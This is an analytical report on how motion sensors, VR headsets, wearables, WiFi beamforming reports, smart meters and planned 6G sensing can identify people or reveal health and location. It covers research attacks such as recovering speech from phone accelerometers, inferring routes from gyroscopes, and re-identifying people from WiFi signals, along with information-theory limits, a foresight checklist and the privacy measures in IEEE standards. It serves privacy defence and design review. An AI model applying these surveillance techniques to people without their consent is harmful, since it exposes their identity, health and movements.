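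The system identified the right player 94.3% of the time from 100 seconds of movement, 73.2% from ten seconds and 48.5% from two. The researchers trained and tested it on separate play sessions, almost always from different days.

Body size is part of the explanation. The most informative features were the headset's greatest height and how far the hands reached, which reflect a player's height and arm length. The top eight body-size features carry about 12 bits of information, enough to distinguish about 4,000 people. Body-size features accounted for 23% of the model's performance, and movement itself for 74%. Practice also makes people easier to recognise. The system identified players with at least 100 recordings more than 99.5% of the time, even though it trained on the same amount of data for each player.

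The table compares the main tests on large groups.

| Study | People | Training and test data | Right person ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koffman and colleagues, wrist | 13,367 | Random seconds from one week | 41% |
| Koffman and colleagues, wrist | 10,770 | Separate days in one week | 5.2% |
| Na and colleagues, hip, activity only | 4,720 | Separate days in one week | 5.9% |
| Na and colleagues, hip, with six personal details | 4,720 | Separate days in one week | 94.9% |
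| Nair and colleagues, head and hands | 55,541 | Separate sessions, almost always on separate days | 94.3% |

The headset data have advantages over the wrist data because they include positions as well as accelerations, cover three parts of the body, and come from players who were all doing the same thing. There is no comparable evidence for WiFi. In the *MultiGait* cross-session test, with a gallery of 199 people, accuracy was near chance, although the visits were weeks or months apart.

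### Players in a different game

A system trained on Beat Saber would be more worrying if it could recognise the same people elsewhere, such as in a virtual support group. *Motion-Based User Identification across XR and Metaverse Applications* (Schach, Rack and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 49 people who each used five applications: two rhythm games, two shooting games and a conversation in a virtual room. The systems identified people accurately within one application but had only limited success across applications. The researchers call the present threat to privacy "moderate at best".

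Each participant used the five applications one after another, with the same headset and in the same laboratory, so time and equipment can't explain the difficulty. The change of activity probably does, because someone slicing blocks to music moves very differently from someone chatting. Schach and colleagues also cite an experiment in which accuracy across two applications was about 30%. That experiment appears to be part of *Movement- and Traffic-based User Identification in Commercial Virtual Reality Applications* (2025), which reports more than 80% accuracy within each of four games when movement was combined with network traffic. Traffic alone gave about 80%, so players might still be identifiable if their movements were hidden.

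In *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification*, Frizzo, Genilotti and colleagues (2026) compared how well eight kinds of model identified 71 people playing an adventure game. They trained the models on one day and tested them on another, when the players had reached a different chapter. They measured hand positions relative to the head so that the models could not identify people by where they stood in the room. Accuracy improved as the models received longer recordings. The transformer, the design that worked best for WiFi in *WhoFi*, did markedly worse than the others, perhaps because 71 players provide too little data for it. Frizzo and colleagues also cite a 2023 field study in which accuracy fell from 86% to 71% over time.

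Most of these systems need retraining before they can recognise anyone new. *Versatile User Identification in Extended Reality using Pretrained Similarity-Learning* (2023) describes a model that avoids retraining by comparing recordings, as *WhoFi* does for WiFi, so an operator could add a new player from a labelled recording.

### Speech from vibration

Sound is vibration, so it can shake a motion sensor slightly. *Gyrophone* (Michalevsky, Boneh and Nakibly, 2014) showed that phone gyroscopes respond to nearby sound. The signal contained only frequencies below 200 hertz, which covers the pitch of many voices but little of what distinguishes one word from another. The researchers could still recover some information about who was speaking and some of the speech. Digital Trends reported that the system picked the right speaker out of ten about half the time.

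The phones' operating systems limited what the researchers could measure. Michalevsky and colleagues noted that some gyroscopes could take up to 8,000 readings a second, but Android passed only 200 to apps and iOS only 100.

Most later attacks use vibrations from the phone's own loudspeaker, which shakes the accelerometer much harder than a voice across the room does. An app without microphone access could therefore pick up what the person on the other end of a speakerphone call is saying.

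Slow sampling leaves traces of the higher frequencies in such a recording. A sensor that takes 200 readings a second can only represent frequencies up to 100 hertz correctly. Without a filter, higher frequencies reappear as lower ones, an effect called aliasing. For example, tones at 150 and 250 hertz both look like 50 hertz. Aliasing preserves traces of speech that would otherwise be lost, but it also mixes them together, so the software has to infer which original sound produced each trace.

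Each model of phone also vibrates differently. Earlier systems learned from recordings from the same phone they would later attack, and did badly on other phones. One system, ISpyU, recognised only 5.1% of words in whole sentences when it had no data from the target phone.

Ji and colleagues got round this problem with LeakForge, which simulates how sound travels from a phone's loudspeaker to its accelerometer. They varied the stiffness, resonance, filtering and sampling over plausible ranges, ran ordinary speech recordings through thousands of simulated phones, and trained a speech recogniser on the results. On real phones that were not used in training, the recogniser identified 46.3% of words correctly on average and 67.7% at best.

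With those scores, an attacker could often learn what a call was about, but could not reliably recover a name or an account number. The attack also requires a malicious app running on the victim's phone while the loudspeaker is on. Headphones and the ordinary earpiece shake the case much less, and Ji and colleagues did not include them. With the simulation, however, an attacker no longer needs to own the victim's model of phone, which had been the main practical obstacle.

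### Routes travelled

Motion sensors can also reveal where a car has been, even if the driver has denied an app access to the phone's location. The phone's gyroscope measures the angle of each turn, and the time between turns gives a rough idea of the distance. If a car turns 90 degrees left, travels for 40 seconds, bends gently right and then turns sharply left, only some routes in a city fit, and each further turn rules out more of them.

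Narain and colleagues built an attack of this kind in 2016. They treated the road map as a network of junctions and searched it for the routes that best matched readings from a phone's gyroscope, accelerometer and magnetic compass. Winding streets leave fewer candidates than a regular grid, where many routes contain the same sequence of right-angle turns. The search is much easier for an attacker who knows where someone lives, because the route then has a known start.

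### Health and personal traits

A system that identifies people from movement can often learn to infer their characteristics with little change. Ibragimov and colleagues point out that researchers can keep the same data and model and replace each person's identity label with one for another trait, such as gender. Even so, 49 of the 62 attacks on headset users in their review dealt with recognition, and only eight with health.

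In *Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement*, health researchers Wang, McGagh and colleagues (2026) present Sensori, a model that turns a day of raw accelerometer readings from the wrist into a list of 768 numbers. They trained it on half a million days of movement from 91,037 people in Britain and China, without using any information about their health. During training, the model learned to fill in missing five-minute stretches of a day and to produce similar lists for different days from the same person.

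The researchers then trained simple models to predict personal traits from these lists. They scored the models by the area under the curve (AUROC), the probability that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Models predicting sex scored 0.996 on British participants who were not in the training data, and between 0.969 and 0.988 on three other groups, including one in the United States. Estimated age had a correlation of 0.84 with actual age in the main British group. Models that combined the lists with age, sex and body mass index scored between 0.83 and 0.91 at predicting whether someone smoked.

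Older methods extracted far less from the same recordings. Using only the average acceleration and how much it varied, the researchers could barely tell men from women, with scores between 0.54 and 0.64. The main British group wore their accelerometers between 2013 and 2015, and the recordings contained information about their sex, age and habits from the start, which makes this a clear case of a latent capability.

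Sensori also improved the prediction of disease. Adding the movement data to a model based on each person's age, sex, body mass index, ethnicity, smoking and drinking significantly improved detection of 52 of 102 existing conditions and prediction of 26 of 87 future diagnoses over six years. The gains were largest for conditions that affect movement, such as Parkinson's disease and multiple sclerosis, but predictions of depression and alcohol problems also improved.

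When a disease is rare, most of the people whom such a model flags would still be healthy, so better ranking does not amount to a diagnosis. Wang, McGagh and colleagues add that some participants may already have had the disease without knowing it. If so, the forecasts would be less impressive as medicine, but an employer or insurer with the same data could learn of an illness before the patient did.

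Using a pretrained model takes much less data than building one. Sensori's code and trained weights are public. *Idiobionics* (2026), a paper on the privacy of robotic prostheses, adapted HarNet10, an earlier public model trained on accelerometer data, using forearm recordings from only twelve people. The adapted model identified what they were doing with accuracy ranging from 57% for one participant to 96% for two others.

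Sensori might also be able to identify people. On a scale where 1 means identical, two days from the same person had a typical similarity of 0.94, compared with 0.61 for days from different people. None of these people were in the training data. Wang, McGagh and colleagues did not test whether the model could pick one person out of thousands, and the days they compared came from a single week with a single device. But Sensori was trained to make days from the same person look alike, so it has already learned much of what re-identification requires. Anyone with suitable recordings can download it and try to identify people.

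## Foreseeing what installed hardware will be able to sense

The Sensori model inferred people's sex and age from wrist recordings that were about ten years old, and WiFi devices had broadcast beamforming feedback for years before anyone used it to identify a person walking. In both cases, the equipment was in use long before anyone knew what its data could reveal. But designers can check much of what turns a device into a sensor before it is installed, when changes are still easy to make. This includes what the device measures, in how much detail, and who can read the result.

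### A procedure for checking a device

The steps below need technical documentation and some knowledge of where the device will be used.

1. List everything the device measures, at the finest detail the hardware allows. This may be much finer than what it normally reports, as it was for the phone gyroscopes whose sampling Android restricted.
2. For each measurement, ask what people do, or what is true of their bodies, that could change it. Include people who don't own the device, such as visitors and neighbours.
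3. Estimate how much information the measurement could carry about each of those things.
4. List everyone who can read the data. Besides the owner and the manufacturer, this may include apps, service companies, strangers within radio range and anyone who can demand stored records. Check compressed copies separately from the original.
5. Find out where labels could come from, such as phone addresses, customer accounts, video footage or volunteers in other buildings.
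6. Write down what still makes extraction costly, and what would remove that cost. Closed firmware and long reporting intervals are both barriers that a software update could lift.

Standards bodies have used simpler checks of this kind for about a decade. *Battery Status Not Included* (Olejnik, Englehardt and Narayanan, 2017) reports that the major web standards bodies had no formal privacy reviews before 2013. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for browsers, has since published a questionnaire that helps authors examine what data a new feature exposes. As of 2017, its official process still did not require a privacy review.

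### How much information identification takes

Information theory can help with step 3. It measures information in bits, and one bit halves a list of equally likely candidates, so picking one person out of M takes log₂ M bits. That is about 7.3 bits for the 161 people in the Karlsruhe BFI test and about 33 bits for the world's 8 billion people.

Thirty-three bits is very little data, and most of the BFI reports that Xiao and colleagues captured could each hold about 11,700. Much of a report describes walls, furniture and noise, and the part that describes a person may have changed by the next visit. Counting the bits a device sends therefore gives only an upper limit on what the data can reveal, and for most modern sensors that limit is too high to rule anything out. The count is more useful for crude sensors. A motion detector that reports only yes or no needs at least eight readings to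 reliably single out one of 161 people, whatever the method of analysis.

The data-processing inequality limits what anyone can recover after a device has summarised its readings. Suppose X is a person's identity, Y is a measurement and Z is a summary calculated from Y alone. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I(X; Y) is the mutual information, the average number of bits that Y provides about X. No future algorithm can restore what the summary leaves out, such as the minute-by-minute pattern behind a half-hourly electricity total. But the inequality covers only the summary on its own. Someone who also has a monthly bill or a video has a second source, and the two together may reveal more than either does alone. Nor does it protect any original readings that the device keeps.

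Fano's inequality connects information with errors. If M people are equally likely and a system picks the wrong one with probability e, then

I(X; Y) ≥ log₂ M − h(e) − e · log₂(M − 1)

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). If a signal carries at most two bits about identity, for example, no system can pick the right person out of 161 more than about 40% of the time. This limit is loose because two bits is an average. A signal could reach it by identifying some people outright and revealing almost nothing about the rest.

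Designers rarely know how many bits a signal carries about identity, but they can use the formula in reverse to calculate a minimum from a test score. The 99.5% accuracy in *BFId* means that each walk's BFI carried at least 7.2 bits about which participant was walking. The best cross-session score for BFI in *MultiGait*, 1.2% among 199 people, gives a minimum of less than 0.01 bits. Because the formula gives only a minimum, a low score does not show that the signal lacks information about identity.

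Each participant in *BFId* came only once, so the calculation doesn't show how many of the 7.2 bits would still help identify someone on another day. Todt and colleagues say that finding a theoretical limit on the privacy risk of BFI is an open problem.

### Why BFI beat CSI

In Karlsruhe, the same simple neural network identified people much more often from beamforming feedback information (BFI) than from channel state information (CSI). This happened even though a WiFi client calculates its BFI from its own CSI, so the BFI cannot contain more information about the person walking past than the CSI does.

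The inequality concerns how much information the data contain, whereas the experiment measured how much one network learned from a limited number of walks. A summary can be easier to learn from than its source. For example, raw CSI contains a random phase offset in every packet, which a network must learn to ignore. BFI leaves out the absolute phase, so a network trained on BFI doesn't have to learn this. This kind of difference could explain the Karlsruhe scores, but nobody has shown that it does. By Fano's inequality, the CSI score of 82.4% among 170 people means that the recordings carried at least 5.4 bits about the walker, and they could have carried all 7.4 bits needed to identify everyone.

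The inequality also doesn't strictly apply, because the BFI was not a summary of the recorded CSI. The two kinds of data need different traffic, so the researchers recorded them on separate WiFi networks. They collected about 285 CSI measurements and 10 BFI reports a second. About 16% of the CSI measurements covered 2,025 sub-frequencies, but the researchers used only those that covered 53, to match the sampling rates of earlier studies. Each CSI measurement they used therefore contained less than a third as many numbers as a BFI report. Todt and colleagues suggest that the detail in each measurement may have mattered more than how often measurements were taken.

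BFI turned out to be easier to intercept than CSI and easier for a simple network to learn from, though an engineer looking at WiFi 5 in 2013 could easily have dismissed it as a degraded copy. Step 4 therefore treats compressed copies as separate sources.

### Four past cases

In June 1989, Hart published a warning about the appliance monitor he had helped invent. Its patent, Hart, Kern and Schweppe's *Non-intrusive appliance monitor apparatus* (1989), followed two months later. A prototype had already run in three homes. From its output, Hart could tell that one resident regularly showered at noon. In another home, he could tell when someone had made the bed, because it was a water bed whose heater ran for shorter periods when blankets covered it.

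Hart foresaw that police might use electricity data to check alibis, that burglars might use it to time break-ins, and that utilities might sell advertisers lists of households that lacked particular appliances. He thought monitoring could spread gradually from a research sample to every home. He believed it was too late to suppress the idea because it was already circulating, so he called for laws to make electricity use as private as a phone conversation. Almost none of the scientists and engineers he consulted saw any danger, and some thought a technical report was the wrong place to discuss it.

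His warning had little visible effect on the first plans for Dutch smart meters 19 years later. *Smart metering and privacy in Europe* (Cuijpers and Koops, 2012) describes two 2008 bills that would have made the meters compulsory. Anyone who refused one risked a fine of up to €17,000 or six months in prison. The meters would have sent grid operators an electricity reading for every 15 minutes. After the Dutch data protection authority objected, the minister required operators to get customers' consent before passing these detailed readings to energy suppliers. The lower house then approved the bills.

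The Dutch consumers' association then commissioned a broader privacy assessment from Cuijpers and Koops, who completed *Het wetsvoorstel 'slimme meters'* (2008) that October. They concluded that the government had not shown why compulsory meters or such detailed readings were necessary. A display inside the home might save as much energy without any readings leaving the house. On 7 April 2009, the upper house refused to accept the bills unless the government changed them.

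Under the revised law, passed in February 2011, people could refuse a smart meter or have remote reading of their consumption turned off. Operators could routinely collect a reading every two months, but needed consent for daily or quarter-hourly ones. According to Van Aubel and Poll's *Smart metering in the Netherlands*, grid operators also dropped a remote off-switch that attackers could have used to cut power to hospitals and police stations. But the meters still store quarter-hourly electricity readings for ten days and provide a reading every ten seconds through a port for the customer's own equipment. The warnings mainly changed who may read the data, so the meters retain much of their latent capability.

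The Battery Status API, a browser feature, let websites read how much charge a device had left. An online word processor could use it to save work more often when the battery was low. According to the May 2012 draft standard, this information had "minimal impact on privacy or fingerprinting". Three years later, Olejnik and others found that Firefox on Linux reported the charge so precisely that a tracking company could recognise the same device on two websites. Repeated readings could also reveal the battery's capacity, which would identify the device for longer. They estimated that even if the charge were rounded to two digits, the charge and predicted charging times together would have millions of possible states. If all were equally likely, they would provide at least 20 bits of identifying information.

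Olejnik and colleagues describe how browser makers responded. Firefox rounded the charge level, but in January 2016 researchers found 22 websites with scripts that used battery data for fingerprinting. Firefox removed websites' access to the feature in March 2017. WebKit, the engine behind Safari, also dropped it, while Chrome still supported it then. The standard's writers foresaw this kind of risk but underestimated it, and checking the values each browser returned would have revealed the problem. A different concern emerged only in 2016, when Uber disclosed that people with a low battery were more willing to pay higher fares.

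The WiFi case took longer. WiFi 5 introduced unencrypted beamforming reports (BFI) in 2013, and *BFId* identified people from them in 2025. Researchers had already used BFI to detect people in 2018, locate them in 2019, measure their breathing in 2022 and recognise their activities in 2023. Five studies had identified people from CSI by 2016. Anyone who read them and knew that clients calculate BFI from CSI could have predicted that BFI might identify people too, nine years before *BFId* confirmed it.

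Todt and colleagues found no earlier investigation of that possibility. Many WiFi sensing papers instead called their systems "privacy-preserving", presumably because they used no cameras. When *BFId* was published, devices were still sending the reports unencrypted.

### Why warnings arrive too late or go unheeded

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that fits several of these cases. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what effects it will have. By the time they know, other products and businesses depend on it, and it is hard to change.

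Encrypting BFI reports would have taken little effort before WiFi 5 devices existed, but Todt and colleagues warn that it would now mean changing the standard and might make devices incompatible. British smart meters had a milder version of this problem. In *Britain's smart meter programme*, Brown (2014) found that early decisions had harmed privacy and that detailed rules on data use, added later, only partly repaired the damage.

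But the risks were sometimes already known. Hart had described the risks of detailed electricity data long before the Dutch government drafted its bills. The minister added the consent requirement only after the data protection authority objected, and the government dropped compulsory meters only after the upper house refused to accept the bills unchanged. Hart had no power to delay a product or a law. A foresight procedure is therefore likely to matter most where someone can delay a design until its designers have answered the questions.

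Collingridge recommended choosing designs that people can correct later. The Battery Status API was one such design. Mozilla released a version of Firefox without it only five months after announcing the decision to remove it. Dutch grid operators similarly used a firmware update to disable the off-switch in meters already installed. Some meters could not receive the update, and the operators now include them in a periodic risk analysis.

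### Mobile networks that sense

The sixth generation of mobile networks (6G) is at an early enough stage that such choices are still easy to make. Its designers plan to include integrated sensing and communication (ISAC), in which base stations detect people and objects from the radio signals they reflect, much as radar does. 3GPP, the partnership of standards organisations that writes the specifications, completed its study of 6G requirements in March 2026, and sensing accounts for 11% of the study in its breakdown by topic (3GPP, 2026). According to IEEE ComSoc's *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21* (2026), 3GPP plans to finish the system architecture in June 2028, the detailed protocols in December 2028 and the accompanying code in March 2029.

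To start with what the network will measure, Günlü, Tomasin and colleagues (2026), in *ISAC Privacy*, expect large antenna arrays and very high frequencies, with narrow beams that can scan an area. The channels will be up to 400 MHz wide. In radar, the smallest difference in distance at which two objects still appear separate is roughly

c / 2B

where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth. At 400 MHz this is about 37 centimetres, which is enough to separate two people standing a metre apart but not an arm from a chest. Much smaller movements still change the phase of a reflection, which is how WiFi can detect breathing.

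Günlü and colleagues sort what the signals could reveal about people, even those not carrying a phone, into three levels. The simplest to obtain is location, including who meets whom and the floor plan of a home. More advanced systems could recognise behaviour, such as posture, gestures and gait, and the most advanced could measure breathing and heart rate.

No commercial 6G network exists to test, so it is uncertain how much the signals will reveal about identity. The best radar system in *MultiGait* identified most walkers within a session but few across sessions, and 6G equipment may do better or worse. Detecting and following people is therefore much more likely to work than recognising a stranger months later.

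Network operators will have easy access to sensing data, and because they could sell it, they have a reason to build an official way to get it out of the network. *Unconsented Sensing* (Sedrati, 2026) adds that collecting the data would expose operators to more theft and more government demands for access. Outsiders might also sense passively without authorisation, which is one of 15 security and privacy issues listed in *Integrated Sensing And Communications (ISAC); Security, Privacy, Trustworthiness and Sustainability* (2026), a report from the European standards body ETSI.

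Labels would be even easier to obtain, because an operator knows roughly where each customer's phone is and could match a reflection to the phone moving with it. Sedrati points out that this would link an apparently anonymous movement pattern to a known device. Todt and colleagues suggested the same method for WiFi, but an operator would not have to deal with changing phone addresses and would often already have the customer's name.

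The remaining barriers are the cost of processing so much data and the lack of a method that reliably recognises people over months, neither of which is a permanent limit of the hardware.

Unlike with WiFi, standards bodies have identified these problems before anyone has installed the equipment. ETSI's list also covers people not connected to the network and the use of AI to process sensing data. 3GPP's *Study on Security and Privacy Aspects of Integrated Sensing and Communication* (2025) is a draft on the same subject. Sedrati objects that the proposed solutions rely too heavily on security and anonymisation, which protect data only after the network has collected it. Sedrati wants sensing to stay off until an authorised request turns it on for a specific purpose, such as finding survivors in a collapsed building.

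Günlü and colleagues suggest that operators might limit a network to one level of sensing when they install it, although they accept that this may not always be possible or desirable. The limit would probably have to be in software. At very high frequencies, a network needs narrow beams to communicate over longer distances, and the antennas that form those beams also make detailed sensing possible, so an operator can't leave them out. The hardware would therefore still be capable of more detailed sensing, which a later software update could enable.

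### AI agents and the cost of extraction

Step 6 depends partly on how much skilled labour an extraction takes. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools, are reducing the amount needed. By 2026 they could do much of the work of taking apart finished software and searching it for security flaws. It is reasonable to infer that this will shorten the time between installing hardware and discovering what it can sense.

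To write software that extracts channel state information (CSI) from another closed WiFi chip, someone has to work out how that chip's firmware operates. If AI agents can do this, CSI could become available on many more of the devices already in use. Agents could also build and test the models that interpret the signals. This may not take much specialist knowledge, since the network in *BFId* was a standard design with almost no signal processing.

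Research from 2026 provides indirect evidence. Ji and colleagues recovered speech from phone accelerometers, using thousands of simulated phones instead of recordings from the victim's model of phone. *Idiobionics* adapted an existing movement model using data from only twelve people. In both cases, software or an existing model replaced data that researchers would once have had to collect, and agents can write software and adapt models.

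Agents will help much less where the missing part is physical. They can't add an antenna to a router, recover information that a meter has averaged away or, unless they find a flaw in the signature check, get around a chip that accepts only firmware signed by its manufacturer. They also can't shorten experiments that need months between recordings. To test recognition across sessions, Todt and colleagues had to invite people back to the laboratory three or four months after their first visit. An operator that already stores labelled recordings would not have to wait.

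A designer can account for this by recording what kind of barrier protects each measurement. If the barrier is that nobody has written the software, there is now little reason to expect the capability to stay latent for long. A lack of labelled recordings from several months is a stronger barrier, at least for outsiders.

### Ranking a long list of warnings

This procedure would probably flag almost everything, because people affect most devices they live with and a creative reviewer can think of a worrying inference for each one. A list of 200 possible risks gives an engineer little reason to change any particular design, so the risks need to be ranked.

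The past cases allow a rough test of ways to rank the entries. Ranking by the amount of data would have failed, because trackers were using the battery feature within four years of its first appearing in a browser, though it offered perhaps 20 bits at a time, compared with thousands in a BFI report. The table compares three other criteria and adds 6G.

| Case | Who could read the data | Closest earlier result | How to undo the design |
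|---|---|---|---|
| Battery Status API | Any website that the user visited | Fingerprinting from other browser properties | Browser update |
| WiFi beamforming reports | Anyone within radio range | Identification from CSI | New standard and compatible devices |
| Dutch smart meters | Grid operators and energy suppliers | Hart's monitor | Firmware update for some functions, new meters for others |
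| 6G sensing | Network operators and their customers | Identification by WiFi and radar within a session | Change to the specification now, updates or new equipment later |

Ranking by access works fairly well. It puts the battery feature and BFI near the top, and it correctly places BFI above CSI, which few people could extract. But it would underrate the Dutch meters, because only a few companies would have received the readings, even though the law would have put a meter in every home.

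The closest earlier result is a better guide. In all three past cases in the table, someone had already made a similar inference from a related signal. A reviewer can find such results by searching the literature, which takes little imagination. But this method would miss a new kind of inference, such as Uber's discovery about low batteries and fares. It would also have missed Hart's monitor, which had no close predecessor.

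This test is biased because it uses cases that are well known because their risks proved real. It can show which criteria would have caught a real problem, but not how many harmless devices those criteria would also have flagged. A fairer test would take all the sensors in common use in, say, 2015, rank them without hindsight, and then check which ones researchers have since learned to exploit.

How hard a design is to undo helps determine which entries to deal with first, although it is a poor guide to how serious a risk is. If a software update can remove a feature, its designers can wait for better evidence. They have less time if the feature will be part of a shared standard or of hardware that stays in place for decades. 6G sensing is therefore near the top of the list. Its operators will have both the data and the labels, and 3GPP plans to complete the first specifications by March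 2029.

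## Technical protections and the standards process

A household has little control over what its WiFi devices broadcast, because a shared standard sets the format and timing of beamforming reports. Volunteers, many from chip and equipment makers, write the WiFi standards, known as 802.11, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) publishes them. Two recent amendments affect sensing. 802.11bf, published on 26 September 2025, gives devices a common way to measure their surroundings, and 802.11bi, published on 23 October 2026, addresses user privacy.

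### How 802.11bf measures a room

Before the WiFi standard 802.11bf, researchers and companies had to build their own ways of getting channel measurements out of WiFi chips. The standard lets devices from different manufacturers measure a room together. Ropitault, Blandino and colleagues, who described its first draft for the US standards institute NIST, list presence detection, smart-building monitoring and remote wellness monitoring among its intended uses.

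IEEE's *Enhancements for Wireless LAN Sensing* (2025), the text of the amendment, makes sensing optional for WiFi 6 and WiFi 7 devices. When an access point starts the process, it works roughly like this:

1. The access point and the other devices exchange lists of what they can measure.
2. The access point sends each device a request that sets the channel width and whether the device will transmit, receive or do both. The device can accept, decline or suggest other settings, and should answer within 20 milliseconds.
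3. At an agreed time, the access point can poll the devices to check that they are available.
4. The access point sends a packet that contains known symbols but no data, and the receiving devices estimate the channel from it. The access point can also tell a client to send such a packet, and either measure it or have other clients do so.
5. If the access point asked for reports, the receiving devices send back their measurements.

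These reports contain channel state information (CSI), rounded to save space, rather than the compressed angles used in beamforming reports. In an optional mode that reduces traffic, each device first sends a number between 0 and 1 showing how much the channel has changed since its last report, and sends the full measurement only if that number reaches a threshold.

A phone or television can also have the access point sense on its behalf, which IEEE calls sensing by proxy. The device that starts a measurement may receive the results even if it neither sent nor received the packets used for it.

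802.11bf could make CSI available on many more devices, because every device that receives a sensing packet passes the measurement to its own management software, whether or not another device requests a report. Manufacturers will decide whether apps can read that data.

### What 802.11bf does about privacy

Todt and colleagues wrote in *BFId* that the sensing standard was being planned without privacy protections. Physics World quotes Strufe, one of the researchers, urgently calling for safeguards in the "forthcoming" standard. IEEE's standards board had approved the text on 28 May 2025, so any later change would need another amendment or a revision.

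The published text provides some protection against eavesdroppers by defining encrypted versions of the requests, responses and measurement reports. If an access point requires protection for its management messages, a device that has not joined the network must set up encryption keys before it can start a sensing session. Otherwise, the access point discards its requests.

A milder setting exempts measurements on 20 MHz channels, which are narrow by current standards. But the Karlsruhe network identified most walkers within a single session from CSI covering 53 sub-frequencies, about as many as an older WiFi signal uses across 20 MHz.

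The standard gives the people in the room much less protection. Devices accept or decline requests, and their software may do this without anyone's approval. If a device declines outright, the initiator must wait for a set time before sending another request. A visitor without a phone has no device to decline with, and the television in the same room may already have accepted. A general notice at the front of the standard advises users of IEEE standards to consider data privacy when applying them, and leaves legal compliance to those users.

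While the text was still a draft, some participants warned that outsiders could eavesdrop on the sensing packets. One comment proposed copying a protection from 802.11az, the standard for measuring distance by WiFi, which lets the two devices agree on secret training symbols. An eavesdropper who doesn't know these symbols, S in the equation R = S · H + N, cannot easily work out H.

In *LB272 Privacy Comments Resolution* (June 2023), Zhang, Du and colleagues proposed rejecting this comment and three others. They argued that without an agreed definition of sensing privacy, the group could not tell what to change. Two of the four barely concerned privacy, since they asked for better compression and for sensing with several access points. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that participants had first raised privacy long before. They wanted the group to define the problem, but also wrote that the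 discussion should not slow the standard down.

Secret training symbols would have protected only the sensing packets. Ordinary WiFi packets begin with known symbols, and a listener can estimate the channel from those.

### Encrypted beamforming reports in 802.11bi

802.11bi grew out of work on phones that change their hardware address to avoid tracking. The IEEE task group acknowledges in its scope statement that complying with the existing WiFi standard "does not sufficiently protect users" from tracking and profiling.

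The plan to encrypt channel reports dates from at least November 2022. According to *Proposed spec texts for protected version of unicast management frames* (Huang, Alexander and colleagues, 2022), the group had already passed a requirement for an optional protected version of several messages between an access point and a client that has joined its network, including CSI and beamforming reports. In March 2025, *11bi D1.0 editorial comments* (Huang, 2025) still listed encryption of beamforming, CSI and channel-quality reports as a feature of the first full draft.

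The main technical difficulty is encrypting the report in time. In the simpler form of sounding, the client must start sending its report a fixed interval after the sounding packet ends (16 microseconds in the 5 GHz band). Kneckt and Sun (2025), two Apple engineers, warn in their proposal *TX Capablities of Robust Beamforming* that some clients may be unable to encrypt a report that quickly. In the other form, the access point sends another message before the client replies, which gives the client more time.

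They therefore proposed that a client announce separately whether it can encrypt each kind of report. Both settings are off by default. The client and access point use encryption for a kind of report only if they have agreed to protect management messages, the client can encrypt that kind of report and the access point can receive it encrypted. The client must then encrypt those reports, and the access point must discard unencrypted ones. If any condition is not met, the client sends unencrypted reports, which anyone can read. IEEE (2025) records an instruction to the editor to add a revised version of this proposal to the draft.

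The feature probably survived into the published standard. The text went through five more drafts before publication, and the task group's public progress reports don't mention whether the feature was kept or removed. According to the working group's web page, IEEE's *802.11 WIRELESS LOCAL AREA NETWORKS*, standards become free to download six months after publication, which for 802.11bi will be in April 2027.

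Software support is at an early stage. In January 2026, Kavita submitted code (*wifi*, 2026) that would let Linux devices use the new amendment's key exchange method. A related patch by Magam (*11bi*, 2026) prepared for three other features, including encryption of the messages a device uses to join a network. Neither patch description mentions beamforming reports. A software update will not bring encrypted reports to every existing device, because chips that cannot encrypt a report in time may need replacing.

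### What encryption would leave exposed

If both devices used encryption, outsiders could not read the reports that enabled the occupancy attack in *Lend Me Your Beam* and the identification in *BFId*.

The access point must decrypt the reports to aim its signal, so its owner can still use them. An internet provider or manufacturer that controls its firmware can too. Encryption therefore does not restrict services such as Comcast's motion detection, or a stalker who lives in the home and runs the router.

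Outsiders can also measure CSI directly from the signals that reach them. Stacey (2026), who chairs the 802.11 working group, described 802.11bi as "privacy enhancements that affect only MAC operation". MAC, or medium access control, is the layer that governs how devices exchange messages. The radio signal, including its known training symbols, stays the same.

Encrypting beamforming reports would still make an outsider's task harder, because in the occupancy tests, reading those reports worked from much further away than measuring CSI directly. A better CSI attack might narrow that difference.

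Older clients will keep sending readable reports, even to a new access point. A single old television in a fixed position would be enough for the occupancy attack. Until the household replaces it, the owner can turn off beamforming if the router has that setting, because clients send these reports only when an access point requests them. This usually weakens the connection for devices far from the router. The router may also have to stop serving several devices at once, because that feature relies on the same reports.

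### Disguising the WiFi signal

Other defences alter the signal itself. A transmitter can deliberately distort each packet, training symbols included, so that the receiver gets

R(f) = S(f) · A(f) · H(f) + N(f)

where A is a distortion that changes at random from packet to packet. The receiver estimates A · H in place of H. It can still read the message, because the data has passed through the same distortion as the training symbols. An eavesdropper, however, sees a channel that keeps changing even when nobody is in the room.

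A listener with two antennas may be able to remove the distortion. Both antennas receive the same distortion, A, so dividing one measurement by the other cancels it and leaves the ratio of the two true channels, which still changes when someone moves. A transmitter can prevent the simple version of this attack by using a different distortion on each of its own antennas. The distortion also makes the network perform worse, because it weakens some sub-frequencies and, if it changes between sounding and transmission, causes the access point to aim its beam using outdated information.

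A reflecting surface can help hide movement from WiFi sensing. It is a panel of many small elements that switch at random how they reflect radio waves, which adds a constantly changing path to the signal. In *IRShield* (2022), Staat, Mulzer and colleagues tested such a panel against an attack that detects movement with ordinary WiFi devices, and reduced the attack's detection rate to 5% or less.

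The panel works with old routers and phones, and because it changes the channel inside the home, it should disturb beamforming reports as well as CSI. But someone has to buy it and put it in a suitable place. It would also interfere with sensing that the residents want, such as fall detection. The 5% figure applies to one method of detecting movement. An attacker who recorded the panel's effect for long enough might learn to distinguish it from a person's.

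### Fewer or noisier reports

Making devices send beamforming reports less often may offer little protection, because discarding many of the reports in the Karlsruhe tests hardly reduced accuracy. A low enough rate would have to help, since one report cannot show a whole stride, but the access point would then be aiming its signal with old information.

*Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback* (2025) proposes differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published value can reveal about the data behind it. A random procedure M meets the standard if, for any two possible inputs x and x′ and any output y,

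Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) = y]

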